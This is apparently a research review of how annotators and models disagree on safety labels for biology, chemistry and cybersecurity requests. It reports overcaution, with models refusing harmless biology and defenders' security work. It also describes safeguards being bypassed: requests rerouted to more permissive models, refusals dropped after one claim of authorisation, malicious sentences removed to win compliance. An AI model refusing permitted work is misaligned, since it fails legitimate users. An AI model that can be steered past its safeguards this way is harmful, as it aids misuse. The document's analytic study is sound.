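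In the same experiment, any two of the five model annotators gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the drugs and weapons items. One answer that split them gave the typical pay of a drug courier. But the models had to label each text safe or unsafe without a written policy, much like the people who got only a short definition of hate speech. A detailed policy might reduce the models' disagreement. All five models are also old by now.

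### Crowd and expert labels in DICES

For human labels, Oesterling and colleagues used the DICES dataset (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). Its conversations come from people who tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The larger part has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India. The smaller part has 350 conversations, all rated by the same 123 Americans, who were recruited across age and ethnic groups.

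These raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and a single "yes" meant the reply was labeled unsafe. The team later excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104. Trust and safety experts, who write a company's rating guidelines and oversee its safety tests, also took part. For each of the 350 conversations, one expert gave a label and a pool of five experts checked it.

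Oesterling and colleagues fitted a rule to each rater's labels and compared it with a rule fitted to the expert labels. They found that some raters judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's, some objected when the chatbot merely changed the subject, and some flagged the chatbot's follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which can encourage a user to continue.

The researchers classify the first pattern as a mistake and the other two as policy ambiguity. This is their judgment, because the method can show what raters react to but not why. A rater who flags conversations with abusive users may have misread the instructions, or may believe that the chatbot should have ended the conversation. The analysis also includes all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues excluded, so carelessness among those 19 may have produced some of the patterns.

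*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023), a study led by Google researchers, compared the remaining 104 raters with the experts. The crowd's majority label differed from the expert label on 34% of the 350 conversations. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts called half the conversations unsafe, so the crowd majority flagged only two in five of those.

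The crowd and the experts disagreed most about the company's own rules on polarizing topics and endorsements. Chance-corrected agreement between the two groups was 0.13 on these rules, compared with 0.20 overall. Both groups cited the rules about equally often, but for different conversations. Wang and colleagues point out that the experts know the internal background to such policies and the crowd does not.

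The experts labelled one conversation unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. In it, a user celebrating the Fourth of July asks which firework the chatbot would like, and the chatbot picks one. An ordinary American rater has little reason to object, since fireworks laws vary by state. Wang and colleagues argue that such differences reflect two kinds of expertise, in company policy and in lived experience, rather than simply crowd errors. Neither kind covers chemistry or medicine, so the comparison does not show what subject specialists would catch.

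Differences between demographic groups were small. Scores for agreement with the experts ranged from 0.16 for White raters to 0.23 for millennial raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Oesterling and colleagues did find some contrasts. For example, college-educated raters marked a reply suggesting tea for a cough as unsafe, while raters with a high school education or less marked it safe.

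*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) tested such effects on requests instead of replies. In the study, 100 people rated 150 requests, most of them borderline, for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Raters' demographic and psychological traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, while features of the requests explained about 27%. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. Race and ethnicity did not predict ratings on their own, though they had small effects on how people rated particular harms, such as harm to children.

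These demographic findings may not carry over to technical requests. DICES covers general conversation, with race, politics and gender as its most common topics, and raters in *PluriHarms* judged a broad mix of harms by their own values. Recognising a dangerous laboratory step probably depends more on training than on age or ethnicity, but neither study tested raters' knowledge of biology, chemistry or computer security.

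### When disagreement is information

Many researchers now argue that developers should keep disagreement as information instead of removing it as noise. Röttger and colleagues say this depends on the purpose of the labels. Two conflicting labels can both be right if the purpose is to survey what people believe. If the purpose is to apply one policy, a conflict means that an annotator has misapplied the policy or that the policy is unclear or incomplete. Refusal training usually has the second purpose. Developers can still learn from disagreement there, but mainly about the policy.

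In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) divide what annotators judge into things anyone can observe, patterns that guidelines can define but that leave some room for doubt, and questions that draw on personal beliefs. A label on one dual-use response can involve all three. Anyone can observe whether the response states a quantity, and an annotator who overlooks it is wrong. Whether the quantity is precise enough to be useful has better and worse answers, though it may take a specialist to tell them apart. Whether the benefit to students justifies the risk is a question of values, so disagreement about it is informative.

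Kraus and Kroll also warn against writing rules so strict that they force agreement. They retell how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Annotators would likewise agree almost perfectly under a policy that called every answer naming a toxic chemical harmful, but they would mislabel a great deal of ordinary safety advice.

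Annotators can sometimes identify their own mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI* on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items with previous disagreement over the label, and gave a one-sentence reason for each choice. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, supported its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason.

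By this test, 37.6% of the items had at least one wrong label. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed any reason that its own writer rejected. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted, though that filter can also remove a sound minority view. Even then, some items kept more than one label, so error explained much of the apparent difference of opinion but not all of it.

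The share might be quite different for safety labels. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere belief from rater error in DICES. The method is also slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or five minutes per item, compared with about one minute for the AIMS students.

Annotators' reasons matter because we cannot tell from the labels alone who is wrong. Suppose one of three annotators marks an answer about a laboratory method as harmful. If the annotator's only reason is that the answer mentions a virus, which the policy allows, this annotator is wrong. If the annotator has noticed that the answer supplies a difficult step that the policy forbids, the other two are wrong, and a majority vote would preserve their error. But if all three understand the answer, and the policy leaves them to weigh risk against benefit, the item is contested.

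## Biology and chemistry requests

Biologists wrote and labelled two sets of test requests in 2026, BioTIER and BioSecBench-Refusal, but neither comes with an agreement score. One team kept only requests on which its reviewers agreed, while the other used published research as its standard for legitimate work. Both sets are useful for testing models, but they give little idea of how often biologists disagree, and there is even less evidence about disagreement over chemistry requests.

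### BioTIER and its consensus rule

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues report in *BioTIER* (2026) that 15 specialists wrote the set's 542 requests by hand for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts. All have PhDs and expertise in a relevant field, such as virology or microbiology. Each request went through three rounds of expert review and entered the set only if the reviewers reached consensus. The team then wrote further requests to fill gaps in coverage, and these went through the same review.

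The requests fall into three tiers, according to who should get an answer.

| Tier | Requests | Who should get an answer | Example of a request type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Nobody, apart from vetted people who test safeguards | Getting round the security screening of DNA orders |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Verified scientists | Improving an experiment that grows a virus over many generations |
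| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone | Telling antibodies from a vaccine apart from those left by an infection |

The middle tier is for requests where the right response depends on who is asking, which the text does not show. In one, a user wants help rewriting a proposal that a biosafety committee has flagged. The user may have a worthwhile project and have explained it poorly, or may want to get a bad project approved. Under the BioTIER rules, a public chatbot should decline and a service for verified scientists should help. If the user is anonymous, a chatbot should refuse requests in the first two tiers, which gives 398 requests to refuse and 144 to answer.

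Marshall and colleagues report no score for the experts' agreement on a request's tier, either in the main text or in the appendices. Their figure of about 96% is how often three model graders agreed on whether a response was a refusal.

By design, the finished set includes only requests on which the expert reviewers agreed. The same 542 requests could remain if they had rejected 58 of 600 candidates, which would mean about 90% agreement, or 1,458 of 2,000, which would mean only 27%. Estimating how often they disagreed requires knowing how many candidates they rejected and why, since reviewers also reject requests that are badly worded or repeat others.

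The consensus rule therefore removes most contested items, which are the requests on which annotators most need guidance. A few may remain, since Marshall and colleagues concede that experts judge risk thresholds subjectively and that "edge cases may persist". But the rule has an advantage for testing models, because when a model departs from a BioTIER label, disagreement among the reviewers is unlikely to be the reason.

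### How 52 models treated the requests

Between April and July 2026, the team sent each request ten times to each of 52 models from ten developers. All of these models are older than today's best. On the 398 requests that a public chatbot should refuse, the rate of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only ten of the 398 were refused by every model, counting a request as refused if the model refused it in at least seven of ten runs. Only four were refused by every model in all ten runs.

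Most models answered more than 98% of the requests in the always-allow tier. The two clear exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7, at 78.7%. The experts had written 60 of the tier's 144 requests to be borderline but still safe, on topics such as how pathogens evolve or the diplomatic history of biological weapons. Sonnet 4.6 refused 23 of those 60 (38%) but only 10 of the other 84 (12%). Opus 4.7 refused 21 of the borderline requests (35%) and 7 of the others (8%).

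Whether those refusals are errors depends on whose policy is used to label them. Under the BioTIER policy they are over-refusals, because the experts agreed that anyone may have this material. But Anthropic may draw the line elsewhere on purpose. In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic writes that it can no longer be sure its newest models would give little help to a sophisticated user doing dangerous research. It has therefore launched recent models with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions, "out of an abundance of caution". The report's main example is Claude Fable 5, so this is only indirect evidence about the two older models.

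A deliberately wide line would explain why the refusals cluster near the boundary. Anthropic's models also refused both conceptual and practical questions more often than other developers' models did, which looks more like a consistent rule than random error. Neither point explains the refusals far from the boundary. Sonnet 4.6 refused three of six harmless questions on protein engineering and two of six on structural biology, and it is hard to see what policy would require that. Some refusals may have been cautious partial answers, because the graders counted a reply as a refusal if it gave general or related information but left out what the user had asked for.

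Developers can quickly change which requests a model refuses. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again in July, a few weeks after the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro now refused 73.5% of the requests it should refuse, up from 45.5%, and nearly all of its refusals came from a filter outside the model, which had accounted for none in the first run. GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20 from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 95%. The experts' labels were the same in both runs, and all four models' answers to the harmless requests hardly changed. Much of the difference between models therefore comes from what developers have chosen to block at a given time.

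Experts and developers differ especially clearly on one theme of 12 requests in the highest-risk tier. Thirty-six of the 52 models answered all 12, and even the strictest, Sonnet 4.6, answered six. Marshall and colleagues call the theme a blind spot, and they may be right, because the requests may look innocent to a filter. Alternatively, most developers may not consider the topic dangerous enough to block. The team withholds the theme's name for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot judge which explanation is better.

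### BioSecBench-Refusal and published research

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) describes 107 tasks for AI agents, which are models that work through several steps with files and tools. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks, and an internal peer review checked their technical accuracy and suitability. The 61 "Routine" tasks adapt analyses from the scientific literature, and each cites a published work to which it would have been relevant. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional and conceal a hazard.

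A "Routine" label records where a task came from, and Wintermute and colleagues stress that it does not mean "perfectly safe". They argue that a model that refuses such a task applies a stricter standard than scientific journals do. The label is easy to defend because anyone can check a citation. But peer reviewers mostly judge whether a study is sound, and journals have printed work that other biologists thought too risky to publish.

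The Red-Team labels depend on information that the wording leaves out. In one task, the user asks for help producing a protein and attaches its sequence in a file. The request reads like everyday laboratory work, and only an analysis of the sequence shows that the protein is toxic. An annotator who didn't open the file would wrongly label the task acceptable. Conversely, one Routine task asks for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom work, and the word "toxin" alone might lead a filter or a hurried annotator to flag it.

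The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and agent software. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate Routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused many Routine tasks also refused many Red-Team tasks (correlation 0.91). Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had started on the task. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react to wording. That is plausible, but the specialists had kept obvious warning words out of the Red-Team tasks, so part of the gap comes from the study's design. Openly dangerous requests would probably give a different ranking.

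In a second experiment, the models acted as annotators. The researchers told them that a task might or might not raise a biosecurity concern and asked them to accept or refuse it, with a reason. Refusing a Red-Team task counted as correct only if the reason matched one a human reviewer had given. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of Red-Team tasks, compared with 13% when they were given only the task. In one GPT-5.5 setup, the provider's filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model rejected another 20%, or about a third of those that got through. These figures are rough because the filters left few runs to study, but they suggest that a model annotator would miss most hidden hazards and mislabel much published biology.

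### Labels taken from official lists

Official lists of pathogens and toxins can replace expert judgment altogether. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 sets of three protein-design requests that differ only in the target protein. A request is "benign" if the target is a human protein, "borderline" if it comes from an organism that needs high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority, and "dual-use" if it is a toxin or comes from an organism under the tightest US controls.

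Everyone who applies these rules correctly will assign the same labels, so there can be no expert disagreement. But the labels depend on the target and not on what the user wants to do with it. One "dual-use" request is for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, a common first step towards an antidote. Wintermute and colleagues count a very similar task, with a snake toxin, as legitimate research. RefusalBench includes a score that rises when a model refuses the dual-use requests and answers the benign ones. A model that declines to design toxin binders can therefore score higher on RefusalBench and lower on Wintermute and colleagues' benchmark.

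*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) kept the labels of several biology datasets separate because they "encode different judgments". One of these datasets, BioCalibrate, has 169 pairs of questions, each with a benign and an adversarial version. Only 104 pairs have published labels under which a model should answer the benign version and refuse the adversarial one.

The choice of dataset also changes how cautious a model appears. Mahato found that the provider refused 33.1% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of questions labelled legitimate, while the same model refused no more than about 14% of the always-allow requests in BioTIER. The two datasets contain different questions, so different labels may explain only part of the gap.

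### Chemistry

Very few figures exist for expert agreement on chemistry requests alone. The best come from *SciHazard*, which pools results for chemistry with those for eleven other disciplines. Other datasets rely mainly on regulation. *SoSBench* (2025) has 3,000 requests in six sciences, including chemistry and pharmacology, built around terms that US and international rules classify as hazardous. *SoSBench* argues that this ensures every request is genuinely harmful. *ChemSafetyBench* (2024) also draws on regulatory standards and uses a GPT model to judge the answers. *FORTRESS*, which tests both risk and over-refusal, groups chemical weapons with biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

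Control lists suit chemistry fairly well because they name particular substances that annotators can look up, but they don't establish whether a question about a listed substance is harmful. One question that Li and colleagues label unsafe in *SciHazard* is about keeping a certain compound stable in storage. It mentions no harm, and a chemist developing an ordinary product could have written it. The label reflects how the researchers generated the question, by combining a regulated substance with a stage of misuse and a technical obstacle. People later inspected all 3,000 questions, but they were checking for specificity, factual errors and duplicates.

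The set's 600 harmless questions use the same alarming vocabulary for a protective purpose. One is about the symptoms to expect after someone swallows an industrial dye. A poisoner could use the answer too, so the harmless label depends on accepting the user's description of the medical setting.

Li and colleagues also graded each question's severity from 1 to 5, using a table that combines how strictly regulators control the substance or other subject of the question with how hostile the purpose appears. A defensive question always gets the lowest grade, even if it concerns the most tightly controlled substance. An attempt to optimise something dual-use gets between 2 and 5, depending on the controls. Unclear cases get the higher grade.

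Three language models applied this table and decided each grade by majority vote. When experts graded 360 of the questions by the same table, they matched the models on 91.38% and were never more than one grade apart. Agreement this high is to be expected when the rules include a default for unclear cases, and it does not show that chemists would have chosen the same table. The sample covered all 12 disciplines, and if each had an equal share, only about 30 questions were about chemistry.

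The three doctoral candidates who rated responses agreed less on overall harm than on the two narrower ratings, workability and added information. The written scales may explain part of that difference. The guidelines described what each level meant for the narrower ratings, but for overall harm they gave little more than the labels "minor", "moderate" and "high", so the candidates had to supply their own standard.

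Li and colleagues report the highest agreement among their three experts, 0.83, for a combined score that multiplies the question's severity by the sum of the two narrower ratings. This figure somewhat overstates how much the experts agreed, because all three scores include the same severity grade for a given question.

The experts also had to check each response against the scientific literature, which a non-specialist could not easily do. In a further experiment, the researchers altered critical values in the answers to 200 harmful questions so that the procedures would no longer work. The single overall harm score from a model judge hardly changed. When they added safety warnings and left the harmful content alone, scores from StrongReject, an existing grading method, fell by 54%. Labels from a model grader without access to chemical or biological references may therefore depend more on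 how an answer sounds than on whether it would work.

### Five research programmes with unclear purposes

Annotators usually see only one request. Anthropic's threat report helps test whether more context would settle the hard cases, because the company's investigators could look at much more than a single message. Anthropic published the report on September 10, 2026 (Bettelheim and Owens, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, 2026). Its biology section describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons.

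| Work | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What the safety classifier did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Better vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Blocked the original requests |
| Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Early warning of dangerous natural strains | Deliberate creation of such strains | Kept the user to Anthropic's weakest models |
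| Grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system | Weakened viruses | Viruses that keep or gain this ability | Allowed it |
| Catalogue and design tool for venom molecules | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Largely allowed it |
| Computer redesign of toxins | New medicines | New toxic agents | Largely allowed it |

The investigators had evidence that no annotator of single requests would have. They could trace how users had hidden their location, and they often knew which institution the work was for. In the bird flu case, the user had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. In the first case, though, some traffic went through a service that kept no record of the content. Even with this evidence, Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible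 efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld their names and institutions partly because it was unsure of their aims.

The user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in such a programme could answer questions about intent honestly and still mislead an investigator.

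The extra context did reveal suspicious behaviour. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. Several users reached Claude through resellers or disguised connections. But Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it, even for harmless research. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its location rules, so the bans do not amount to a "harmful" label on the research.

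Anthropic chose these five cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of biology requests. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential.

The poxvirus application also shows how one company can reach two verdicts on the same text. Anthropic designed its classifier to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A proposal to study how a virus can be weakened falls outside that scope, so "acceptable" was the correct label. The threat investigators found the proposal worrying because they were looking for any work that might support a weapons programme. Each verdict follows from its own policy, so neither is a label error.

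The dispute extends to the term "over-refusal". After Anthropic banned the accounts in the first case, the platform's operators returned within days. They then had Claude write code that sent biology requests to other companies' more permissive models, and they described this work to Claude as a way to reduce over-refusal. By the BioTIER labels, a public chatbot should perhaps refuse many of the requests that such a system diverts, but they were probably ordinary work for the virologists who used the platform. Anthropic concludes that no classifier can reliably determine a user's intent in highly technical dual-use research, and that it should offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has verified.

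## Computer security requests

A user's intent is at least as hard to determine in computer security as in biology, because defenders spend much of their time doing what attackers do, and either could ask for the same code in the same words. When an engineer learns of a possible flaw, the surest way to find out whether anyone could use it is to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Chris Anley, chief scientist of the security company NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, that it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, because the flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. After the repair, the engineer runs the exploit again to see whether it still works.

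Users can say who they are and why they are asking, but anyone can make the same claims. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026), researchers told four models that an attack was authorised penetration testing, meaning a simulated attack that the system's owner has agreed to. Across 400 runs, no model kept refusing after a single reminder that the work was authorised.

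### Five ratings in place of one label

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) asks annotators to ignore a request's stated purpose. Most of the team worked at Irregular, an AI security company. They had noticed that three leading models refused to copy password files from a company's cloud storage and erase the activity logs when the request began with an openly malicious sentence. All three complied with a request for the same actions when that sentence was left out.

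In their framework, security experts give each request five ratings based on its technical substance.

| Rating | What the experts judge | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully | Four levels, from almost none to near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were an attacker | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic |
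| Technical complexity | How much skill the response would display, whatever the user's own skill | Four levels, from layperson to expert with ten or more years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How far a full response could improve the defences of the user or their organisation | Four levels, from negligible to essential |
| Expected legitimate frequency | How often people with legitimate reasons would send such a request | Five levels, from almost never to routinely |

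The experts assume an attacker when they rate risk and think only of legitimate users when they rate frequency, so they never have to decide which kind of user sent the request. For the password files request, they rated the contribution as meaningful, the risk as medium, the complexity as low to moderate, the defensive benefit as limited and the frequency of legitimate use as low.

The paper explains the first rating with four requests about a private collection of code, each asking for more than the last:

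1. **Find syntax errors and unused parts.** This contributes almost nothing to an attack.
2. **Find common security flaws.** The contribution is minimal, because the answer would point to weaknesses without showing how to use them.
3. **Find the flaws and write an exploit for each.** The contribution is meaningful, because the model would do the main technical work, though an attacker would still have steps left.
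4. **Find the flaws, write the exploits, look for vulnerable systems on the internet and attack them.** The model would carry out nearly the whole attack.

Labeling by topic would put the last three requests in the same category. Their ratings differ, but the ratings don't determine where refusal should begin. The third request is for work that Anley says defenders need to do, so a developer might reasonably allow it despite the meaningful contribution.

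Each developer has to write a policy that turns the five ratings into a decision, and Linder and colleagues give three examples. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Under that policy, a model would refuse to help strengthen a company's domain-name settings, because the experts rated the request as medium risk. The other two policies would allow it. Only the most permissive policy would let a model switch off security alerts for a chosen range of network addresses. Developers can therefore treat the same request differently even when experts agree on all five ratings.

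### How disagreement changed the categories

The experts began by writing requests that they considered benign, dual-use or malicious. They rated each request on a first set of properties, then looked for pairs with identical ratings that a sensible policy might still treat differently. Each such pair led the team to add a property or redraw the boundary between two levels, and the team dropped properties that failed to separate these pairs. Cases where the experts disagreed or felt unsure prompted many of these changes.

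Experts can rate similar requests differently depending on context. Two requests in the paper are about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a particular network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both in the same category. The experts rated the network-device request higher for risk and complexity and lower for legitimate frequency, since many ordinary programs start automatically on Windows.

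Linder and colleagues report "only minor disagreement" between experts on offensive action contribution. They give no agreement score for this or any other rating, and they don't say how many experts took part. Even a high score would be hard to generalise from, because these experts had argued over the definitions together, and new annotators with only the written scales might agree less.

The other ratings were evidently harder. The experts disagreed on whether extracting data from a Windows account database takes the skill of an apprentice or of a practitioner. The team calls legitimate frequency "highly subjective" because experts rely on what they have seen at their own workplaces. It suggests using data on real requests instead. Some examples in the appendices have ratings, such as "primary execution", that are not on the published scales. These ratings are probably left over from an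 earlier version, so it is unclear how the experts would rate those requests under the final one.

*Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the paper, describes three levels for every rating, while the paper has four or five. Agreement could differ between the two versions, since annotators are more likely to pick the same level when there are fewer of them.

### Judging content or judging intent

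The main argument for judging content is that annotators can see it. Two experts who disagree about what a script would do can examine the script, but they cannot check whether the user is a security engineer. Judging content also means that an attacker gains nothing by inventing a job title.

The same scan is routine maintenance if the owner has agreed to it and a crime if not, but the request is identical in both cases. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, therefore want models to reason about intent and authorisation. They point out that authorisation in real security work is explicit and auditable. Companies do keep such records, but an annotator who sees only a chat message cannot consult them.

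Annotators who ignore stated intent also ignore admissions of bad intent. Linder and colleagues treat models as inconsistent for refusing the openly malicious version of the password request and accepting the other. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, by contrast, a declared plan to do harm is a good reason to refuse. A claim of good purpose is weak evidence because attackers have an incentive to make it, but hardly anyone falsely claims a bad purpose. Annotators could therefore sensibly disregard claims of good purpose while still counting admissions of a bad one.

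Neither approach works well when an attacker splits a job into small requests. Linder and colleagues discuss an espionage operation that used Anthropic's models. Anthropic disclosed the operation in 2025 and calls it GTG-1002. Many requests in such an operation would get low ratings for offensive contribution, and their wording might not reveal the purpose. An annotator would have to see the whole series to recognize it.

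For AI agents, which act on real systems, there is a third option. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, propose that the agent should inspect the target before it decides, then weigh what it finds together with the user's stated intent. They sort targets into three groups:

- **Always refuse:** government, healthcare, power and transport systems.
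- **Always allow:** practice systems built for training or testing.
- **Depends on context:** everything else.

The first two groups give annotators a fairly clear rule, although a hospital's own security team might object to the first. But Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most security work currently falls into the third group, and they leave its boundaries to later research. Agents also rarely behave as the proposal recommends. When eight models worked on realistic versions of sites from the always-refuse group, the agent checked the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

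### Prompt banks that sort code from knowledge

The highest agreement scores in this field come from an easier task. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026), five models from different companies labelled 3,133 requests from four public tests of malicious requests. They labelled a request "code" if it asked for working software and "knowledge" if it asked for an explanation in words. For example, asking for a program that records keystrokes is code, while asking how such programs work is knowledge.

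Fleiss' kappa was 0.876 across the 2,488 requests for which all five models returned a usable label. It excludes the other 645, which each had at least one error or unreadable reply. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) repeated the exercise with a second panel of five models and a larger bank of 6,675 requests. The table compares the scores.

| Source of requests | Majority labels | Kappa, first panel | Kappa, second panel |
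|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (harmful behaviours) | Mostly knowledge | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| CySecBench | Mixed | 0.775 | 0.664 |
| RMCBench | All code | −0.001 | −0.012 |
| MalwareBench | All code | 1.000 | −0.006 |
| Whole bank | Mixed | 0.876 | 0.767 |

The scores near zero are an extreme case of the base-rate problem. All 473 RMCBench requests received the majority label "code", and two or three dissenting votes among about 2,300 would be enough to produce a kappa of −0.001. On MalwareBench, the first panel voted "code" every time, which makes kappa undefined (zero divided by zero), although the paper reports it as 1.000. The second panel cast a few dissenting votes, and its kappa was −0.006 even though 98.9% of its pairs of votes matched. Only the mixed sets can show whether the models separate the two kinds of request. Among those sets, CySecBench, whose wording is often ambiguous, had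 the lowest scores.

These scores all measure agreement about the form of the expected answer, not about harm. The verb in the request usually indicates the form, and both labels cover dangerous and harmless requests. For example, the instructions classify a plan for a terrorist attack as "knowledge". Young and Moody did not compare the models' labels with human ones. They also tried adding "mixed" and "unclear" as options, but agreement fell, mostly because the models differed over "mixed", so they kept two labels. The two-label score was higher partly because the models could not label a request as ambiguous.

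The second bank describes its 4,748 "code" items as requests for malicious software, a description that comes from their source datasets. Just over half of the items come from two collections written to look legitimate. One presents its requests as security tests, audits or research, and the other consists of ordinary-looking developer requests that never mention a harmful aim. The panel was not asked whether these requests are harmful, and people might disagree a great deal about that.

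Both panels reached a majority on 3,031 requests from the first bank, and they gave the same label to 97.6% of these. Young and Moody take this as evidence that the distinction is stable because, they say, the panels had no model in common, but their lists show Qwen3-Coder-Next on both. The panels were therefore less independent than described, though one shared model out of five probably made little difference to such a high figure. The second paper also counts 98 requests in the first bank as ambiguous, while the first paper reports none.

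One provider's content filter blocked 123 requests before a model on the second panel could label them, and 115 of these came from AdvBench. If filters block the most alarming requests, an agreement score that excludes them is based on a somewhat less alarming dataset.

### Why three authors agreed on 1,000 responses

People have reached even higher agreement on responses to programming requests. Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025), in *Code Red!*, wrote 509 harmful requests about malware, copyright violations and other misuse, and collected answers from 70 models. Three of the authors then independently labelled a sample of 1,000 answers as one of the following:

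- a refusal
- a refusal that adds harmless information
- an answer with a warning
- a direct answer

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.95, well above the scores for most general safety datasets. Much of this agreement came from preparation, as the three annotators discussed the labels, wrote longer definitions and chose examples before they started. They were also researchers on the project, so they knew what each label was meant to capture, whereas hired annotators would have had to work this out from the instructions.

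The task was also easier because the team had discarded vague and dual-use requests, so the labellers could assume each request was harmful and look only at what the model did. Anyone can see whether an answer contains a warning. The scoring also raised measured agreement, because it counted a difference between neighbouring labels as minor, and most disagreements were of that kind.

Some disagreements arose because annotators overlooked a brief warning inside a long answer, a simple label error. Others concerned how much help a reply can contain and still count as a plain refusal. The definitions evidently left this open to different readings, despite the discussion beforehand.

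Discarding dual-use requests did not remove every doubtful case. Models answered nearly half the requests about remote access tools, and Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that this may be because such tools have many legitimate uses, including technical support. The requests described an illicit use, but perhaps not clearly enough. The team had already classified these requests as harmful, so under the four labels a direct answer to one of them counts as harmful. The alpha of 0.95 therefore does not measure agreement on that earlier classification.

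### Refusals of defenders' requests

Campbell and colleagues recorded how three models from 2024 responded to 2,390 messages from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They assumed that the requests were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Refusals were most common for requests about making systems more secure (43.8%) and analysing malware (34.3%).

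No expert labelled the individual requests. The team counted every one as legitimate because it came from an approved competition, much as BioSecBench-Refusal counts tasks as routine because they come from published research. That is a sensible assumption about the students, but a public chatbot should not necessarily answer every request in full. One student asked for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. An annotator who saw only that message could reasonably call it harmful.

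The refusal count is also doubtful. A program counted a response as a refusal if it contained any of a set list of phrases. One was "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. When three authors checked 200 responses by hand, they found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%. The authors agreed well (Fleiss' kappa 0.80), so the program was the less reliable measure. Campbell and colleagues call their rates upper bounds and say that the patterns still hold, but this is less certain for malware analysis, where false matches are especially likely.

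Their most surprising result is that users who mentioned authorisation, for instance by saying that they were on the defending team, were refused more often (21.8% against 11.6%). The researchers suggest that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. To test this, they removed the claims and sent the requests again, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. But judging by the published rates, only about 130 requests contained a claim, so refusals fell from roughly 29 to 18. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests that combined a claim with words such as "exploit", is based on about ten requests.

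The result seems to conflict with the 400 runs in which a claim of authorisation was enough. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models, tasks and methods, and because the software in the 400 runs repeated the claim after a refusal. Together they suggest that a model's reaction to a stated purpose depends heavily on the setting, which is another reason not to use that reaction as a guide to the correct label.

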